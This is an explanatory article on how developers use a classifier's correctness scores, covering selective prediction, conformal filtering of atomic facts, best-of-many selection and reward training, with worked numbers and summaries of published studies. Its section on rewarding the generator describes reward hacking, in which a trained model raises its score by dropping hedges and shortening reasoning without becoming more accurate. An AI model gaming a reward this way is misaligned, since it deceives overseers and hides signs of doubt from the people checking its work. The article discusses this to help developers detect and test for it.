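Developers can use a classifier's scores to withhold doubtful claims, remove doubtful statements from long answers, or choose among many attempts at the same question. The classifier's worst mistakes affect some of these uses more than others. Withholding claims works well if the scores are right on average. Removing statements goes wrong if even one false statement in an answer gets a high score. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of hundreds of attempts, the chosen answer may be wrong most of the time, even if the classifier very rarely gives a wrong answer a high score.

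### Withholding a claim or sending it to a person

In selective prediction, a system answers only when the score exceeds a threshold. Otherwise it abstains or passes the claim to a person. Coverage is the share of claims it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. For the five example claims from the AUROC explanation, a threshold of 0.5 gives a coverage of 4/5 and a risk of 1/4. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowers coverage to 2/5 and risk to zero.

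The best threshold depends on what mistakes and abstentions cost. Let W be the cost of a wrong answer, A the cost of abstaining and p the probability that the claim is correct. Answering costs (1 − p)W on average, so the system should answer when this is less than A:

p > 1 − A / W

If a wrong answer costs $100 and a person's check costs $10, the threshold is 0.9. If the person gets 5% of the claims wrong, abstaining costs $10 + 0.05 × $100 = $15, and the threshold drops to 0.85.

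This rule treats the score as a probability, so it needs a calibrated classifier. If the classifier was trained on another dataset, developers should recalibrate it before they set a threshold this way.

A developer may instead want to limit the risk, for example to 5%. The threshold can then be lower than 0.95, because risk is an average over all the answered claims. If half of those claims have a 0.99 probability of being correct and the other half 0.91, the risk is 5%, although each claim in the second half has a 9% chance of being wrong.

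Xiao and colleagues compared three sources of scores for Llama3-70B's answers to MMLU questions. They report that, at a risk of 5%, the multi-model classifier allowed 30.0% more coverage than Llama3-70B's own confidence and 10.8% more than a single-model classifier. They don't report the coverages themselves, so these gains could be percentage points or relative increases.

The gains in coverage are probably in percentage points. Llama3-70B answers 78.3% of the questions correctly, and its own confidence has an AUROC of only 0.584. If accuracy never falls as confidence rises, its coverage at 5% risk is at most 17%. A relative increase of 30% would bring the multi-model classifier to 22% at most. But the classifier's AUROC of 0.849 suggests a coverage of around 50%, assuming the scores of correct and incorrect answers each follow a bell curve. A gain of 30 points fits that estimate much better.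 On the 3,511 test questions, the gains would mean about 1,050 more answers than with Llama3-70B's own confidence, and about 380 more than with the single-model classifier.

These comparisons use test answers that already have grades. In practice, a developer has to set the threshold in advance using a separate graded sample, and the risk on new claims may be higher than on that sample. With 500 accepted claims and a true risk of 5%, the measured risk has a standard error of about 1 percentage point. A developer who must stay below 5% should therefore choose a threshold with a measured risk closer to 3%.

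### Removing doubtful facts with a guarantee

The scores can be used to remove doubtful claims from an answer and keep the rest, so that one doubtful date doesn't require withholding a whole biography. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) proposed this in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. They set the threshold for removal with conformal prediction, a statistical method that limits how often a filtered answer still contains a false claim.

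Suppose a developer has 99 graded answers and wants at most 10% of filtered answers to contain an error. The method works as follows:

1. Split each of the 99 answers into atomic facts, score every fact, and have people mark each one true or false.
2. For each answer, write down the score of its highest-scoring false fact. This is the answer's calibration score, and removing every fact at or below it would leave only true facts. An answer without false facts gets the lowest possible score.
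3. Sort the 99 calibration scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
4. In each new answer, remove every fact that scores at or below the threshold, and rewrite the rest as a single text.

For example, suppose an answer contains three true claims, which score 0.95, 0.80 and 0.40, and one false claim, which scores 0.70. The answer's calibration score is 0.70. A threshold of 0.70 would remove the false claim, but also the true claim that scored 0.40.

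The general rule is to take the k-th smallest of n calibration scores, where α is the allowed error rate and k is rounded up to a whole number:

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90

The proof assumes only that the new answer and the 99 old ones are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The new answer also has a highest-scoring false fact, though which one is unknown. Its score is equally likely to fall in any of 100 positions relative to the 99 calibration scores. In 90 of those positions, it is no higher than the threshold, so the filter removes it and every other false fact. The chance that only true facts remain is therefore at least 90%.

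This guarantee holds for any scoring method, even an uncalibrated classifier or random numbers. But bad scores lead to a high threshold, which removes most of the true facts too. The answer is useful only if the classifier rarely gives a false fact a high score.

The number of graded answers limits how strict the target can be. With 50 graded answers and a 1% error target, k is 51. There is no 51st score, so the filter has to remove everything. A 1% target needs at least 99 graded answers.

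Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. They labelled the facts themselves because they had found many errors in crowd workers' labels. They got the best results by having GPT-4 answer each prompt five more times and scoring each fact by how many of those answers contained it. For biographies, filtering raised the share of answers without a false fact from under a third to about 80%, while keeping around half of the facts. For Natural Questions, removing about a quarter of the facts raised that share by roughly 15 percentage points.

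### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over all answers. If biographies of famous and obscure people are equally common, a filter meets the target when 98% of the biographies of famous people are free of errors but only 82% of those of obscure people are. The 90% is also an average over calibration sets. With 99 graded answers and no tied scores, the true rate varies around 90% from one calibration set to another, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Mohri and Hashimoto calibrated on 25 answers and tested on the other 25, and the rate they measured had a standard deviation of about 9 points.

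An empty answer contains no false facts, so it counts as a success. Suppose the filter empties 60 of 100 answers, and 10 of the other 40 contain errors. The filter has met its 90% target, but a quarter of the non-empty answers contain errors.

The same problem arises when each answer is a single claim. Conformal filtering is then a form of selective prediction, but it limits wrong answers as a share of all claims, including those the system doesn't answer. Risk, as defined above, is the share of answered claims that are wrong, which can be much higher.

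In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the generator a reference text for each question and filtered its answers with several kinds of score. When they set a high target, many filtered answers were empty or too vague to be useful. They recommend reporting the share of answers that aren't empty, the share of those that are free of errors, and whether the filtered text still contains enough to answer the question.

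They also tested what happens when the graded answers differ from the new ones. Answers from Qwen3-4B fell short of the target when they set the threshold with Mohri and Hashimoto's 50 graded GPT-4 answers per dataset. The shortfall was larger at stricter targets and largest for mathematics. Some scores that measure whether the reference text supports a fact still met the target, but they removed many more true facts and were less reliable with two other generators.

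This test changed more than the generator. People had labelled the GPT-4 answers, while gpt-5-nano labelled the new ones, and GPT-4 had answered without a reference text. We therefore can't tell how much harm comes from changing the generator alone, but the result does show that developers can't simply reuse someone else's graded answers, even for the same kind of question.

In another test, Chen and colleagues replaced between 10% and 50% of the true facts with plausible false ones written by gpt-5-nano. They kept a false fact only if the language model judged that it might have written the fact itself. The share of error-free answers dropped far below the target. Adding the same proportion of false facts to the calibration data restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty. When they added too few, the share of error-free answers was still below the target.

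These false facts were probably harder to detect than most natural errors, because Chen and colleagues selected them for plausibility. But the result shows that if the scores can't separate true facts from false ones, recalibration can restore the promised error rate only by removing more text.

A small model with 184 million parameters, trained to judge whether a text supports a statement, gave scores about as good as those of much larger prompted models. The paper reports that the small model uses more than 100 times less computation than gpt-oss-20b. The paper's estimates for a single pass give a factor of about 29, but prompting the larger model five times and averaging the results, as in some of the experiments, would raise that to nearly 150.

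### Learning a score that keeps more of the answer

In *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026) trained a scoring function so that filtering keeps as many true statements as possible. Removing one step from a chain of reasoning can leave a later step without support, so their filter keeps a step only if it also keeps every earlier step it depends on. They took this rule from Rubin-Toles and colleagues.

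The scoring function is a logistic regression. An appendix lists 31 features for each step, although the description of the training set-up gives 30. One is how often the step reappears when the model solves the problem again. Eight describe properties such as whether the step is consistent with earlier ones, twelve record the mathematical topic, and ten describe the step's place in the dependency graph.

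Training this function through the filter is difficult because the filter makes a hard choice. A tiny change in a step's score usually changes nothing, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. During training, Hittesdorf and colleagues replace the choice with a smooth probability of keeping the step:

p = σ((τ − r) / T)

r is the step's estimated risk of being wrong, τ is the threshold, and T controls how gradually the probability of keeping a step falls as its risk rises. With T = 0.1, a step whose risk is 0.3 below the threshold has a 95% probability of being kept, and one 0.05 below has a 62% probability. In each round of training, they set a threshold on part of the data, filter the rest, and adjust the weights to keep more true steps. At test time they go back to the hard filter, so the usual guarantee applies.

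The table shows results for GPT-5-mini's solutions to 202 competition problems. The solutions averaged 7.3 steps. The older score relies on how often a step reappears across repeated solutions.

| Target | Error-free: older score | Error-free: learned score | Steps kept: older score | Steps kept: learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 97.1% | 96.6% | 0.73 | 1.76 |
| 95% | 94.9% | 95.6% | 1.44 | 2.31 |
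| 94% | 94.1% | 94.1% | 1.74 | 3.56 |
| 90% | 89.7% | 89.6% | 3.33 | 5.99 |

The learned score kept far more of each solution. It missed four of the eight targets from 90% to 97%, but by at most half a point, which is well within the sampling error for so few problems. Without filtering, 81.2% of the solutions had no false step. Even with the learned score, raising that to about 97% meant removing three quarters of the steps.

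In one example, all 12 steps of a solution were correct, but the solution used an uncommon method that the model rarely repeated. The older score removed every step at the 94% target, while the learned score kept nine. Most of the score for one of those nine steps came from its position and its connections to other steps. Hittesdorf and colleagues warn that the way they treated entirely wrong solutions influenced the graph features, so the learned score may do worse on reasoning that is well organized but false.

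The gains were smaller on FELM, a set of 710 mathematics, science, reasoning and world knowledge problems with shorter solutions. The learned score met nine of the ten targets there and kept more than the older score did at six of those nine.

Hittesdorf and colleagues also trained an ordinary classifier, XGBoost, to predict from the same features whether each step was correct. With its scores, the filter kept almost nothing at strict targets. A likely reason is that ordinary training rewards being right about most steps, while the conformal threshold depends on the highest-scoring false step in each solution. A few false steps with high scores are enough to raise the threshold above nearly every true step. With so few problems, the more flexible XGBoost model may also have overfitted. A high AUROC for single facts therefore doesn't ensure that the filter will keep much of the answer.

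### Choosing the best of many attempts

A developer can also have the generator answer a question many times and keep the answer with the highest score. Generating more answers usually helps at first because it raises the chance that one is correct, but it also raises the chance that the classifier scores a wrong one too highly.

Suppose a generator's attempts at one question are of three kinds:

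| Kind of attempt | Share | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30% | 0.98 |
| Wrong, and the classifier detects it | 69.9% | 0.02 |
| Wrong, but the classifier strongly favours it | 0.1% | 0.99 |

On ordinary attempts, this classifier looks almost perfect, with an AUROC above 0.998 and an ECE of about 0.02. But the attempt with the highest score is correct only if the sample contains a correct attempt and none of the third kind. With N attempts, the probability of that is 0.999^N − 0.699^N:

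| Attempts | Chance that the chosen answer is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 10 | 96% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 400 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 37% |

As the number of attempts grows, the accuracy of the chosen answer depends increasingly on the few attempts with the highest scores, which in this example are all wrong. If most of them were correct, accuracy would keep rising or level off. AUROC hardly reflects whether these few attempts are correct, because it gives equal weight to every pair of one correct and one incorrect attempt.

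In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used a 6-billion-parameter model from the GPT-3 family to write solutions to grade-school math problems, and an early verifier of the same size to score them. Choosing the highest-scoring solution became more accurate as the number of solutions per problem grew to 400, then became less accurate. They attributed the decline to larger searches being more likely to find incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly. In most of their tests they used 100 solutions, which gave most of the benefit with much less computation.

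They also found that a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, and suggest that verifiers may rely on fairly coarse heuristics. Such heuristics would make the problem worse, since a wrong solution can satisfy them by chance.

Later evidence is mixed. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) concludes that verifier mistakes are the underlying reason such searches stop helping, especially on harder problems and on problems unlike the training data. By contrast, *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reproduces results from 2024 in which every verifier improved as the number of solutions grew. The problems were algorithmic puzzles, grade-school mathematics, and harder mathematics on which the verifiers had not been trained.

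These results don't contradict each other, because accuracy can rise over the whole range that one study tests and still fall with a larger sample. The turning point depends on how often the generator produces a wrong answer that the classifier strongly favours. A better generator won't necessarily move the turning point to a larger sample size. It gives more correct answers, but its wrong answers can also be harder to detect, as with DeepSeek-V3.1's fluent but false reasoning.

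One remedy is to rely less on the single highest score, as *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* suggests. Cobbe and colleagues got better results by taking a majority vote among the top-ranked solutions. In the example above, 1,000 attempts contain on average one wrong answer of the third kind and about 300 correct ones. A vote among the ten highest-scoring attempts would be right more than 99% of the time. Voting fails if the classifier gives high scores to a common misconception, because many of the top attempts may give the same wrong answer.

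### Rewarding the generator

A developer can also train the language model to produce answers that the classifier scores highly. Xiao and colleagues mention reinforcement learning as a use of confidence scores, but they tested selective prediction instead.

Choosing among attempts leaves the generator as it was, whereas training makes highly scored wrong answers more common. A widely used form of this training rewards a high score and penalizes the generator for moving away from its original behaviour. In the ideal solution, each answer's new probability is proportional to

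original probability × e^(score / β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Take the three kinds of attempt from the example. With β = 0.01, about 99% of the trained generator's answers are correct. With β = 0.001, the small difference between scores of 0.98 and 0.99 becomes a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, and only about 1% are correct. Moderate training would make this generator excellent, and stronger training would ruin it while its average score continued to rise.

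Real training doesn't reach the ideal solution, and a generator may never find the answers that fool the classifier. But the generator has more ways to fool a classifier that reads the reasoning. If the classifier has learned to give lower scores for hedging and length, the generator can raise its score by dropping the hedges and writing less, without becoming more accurate. In the Toyota example, Qwen3-8B could leave out its remark about 1957 and still answer 1958. Both the classifier and a person reading the reasoning would then lose a useful sign of doubt.

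### Why selected answers need their own test

Selective prediction keeps high-scoring claims of a kind that an ordinary test set already contains, but the highest-scoring of 1,000 attempts comes from a different population. In the example, the answers chosen this way have an average score of 0.99, but only 37% are correct.

A developer should therefore test the classifier on answers that have gone through the same selection. For each held-out question, the developer generates the full number of attempts, chooses one as the finished system would, and has only that one graded. With 400 questions and 100 attempts each, the generator writes 40,000 answers, but people grade only 400. If about 80% of the chosen answers are correct, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 2 percentage points.

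The test has to use the same number of attempts as actual use, because a classifier that works well with 10 attempts may fail with 1,000, as it does in the example. Conformal thresholds and corrections to the scores also have to be computed from selected answers, because ordinary graded answers are not exchangeable with the ones users will see.

When the classifier's scores are used as a reward to train the generator, the classifier needs a new test after each round because the generator keeps changing. The labels for that test have to come from people or reference answers, since the classifier would give high scores to the mistakes it had rewarded. Adding the newly graded answers to the classifier's training data can correct the mistakes found so far, but the next round may produce different ones, so the next test also needs new questions.
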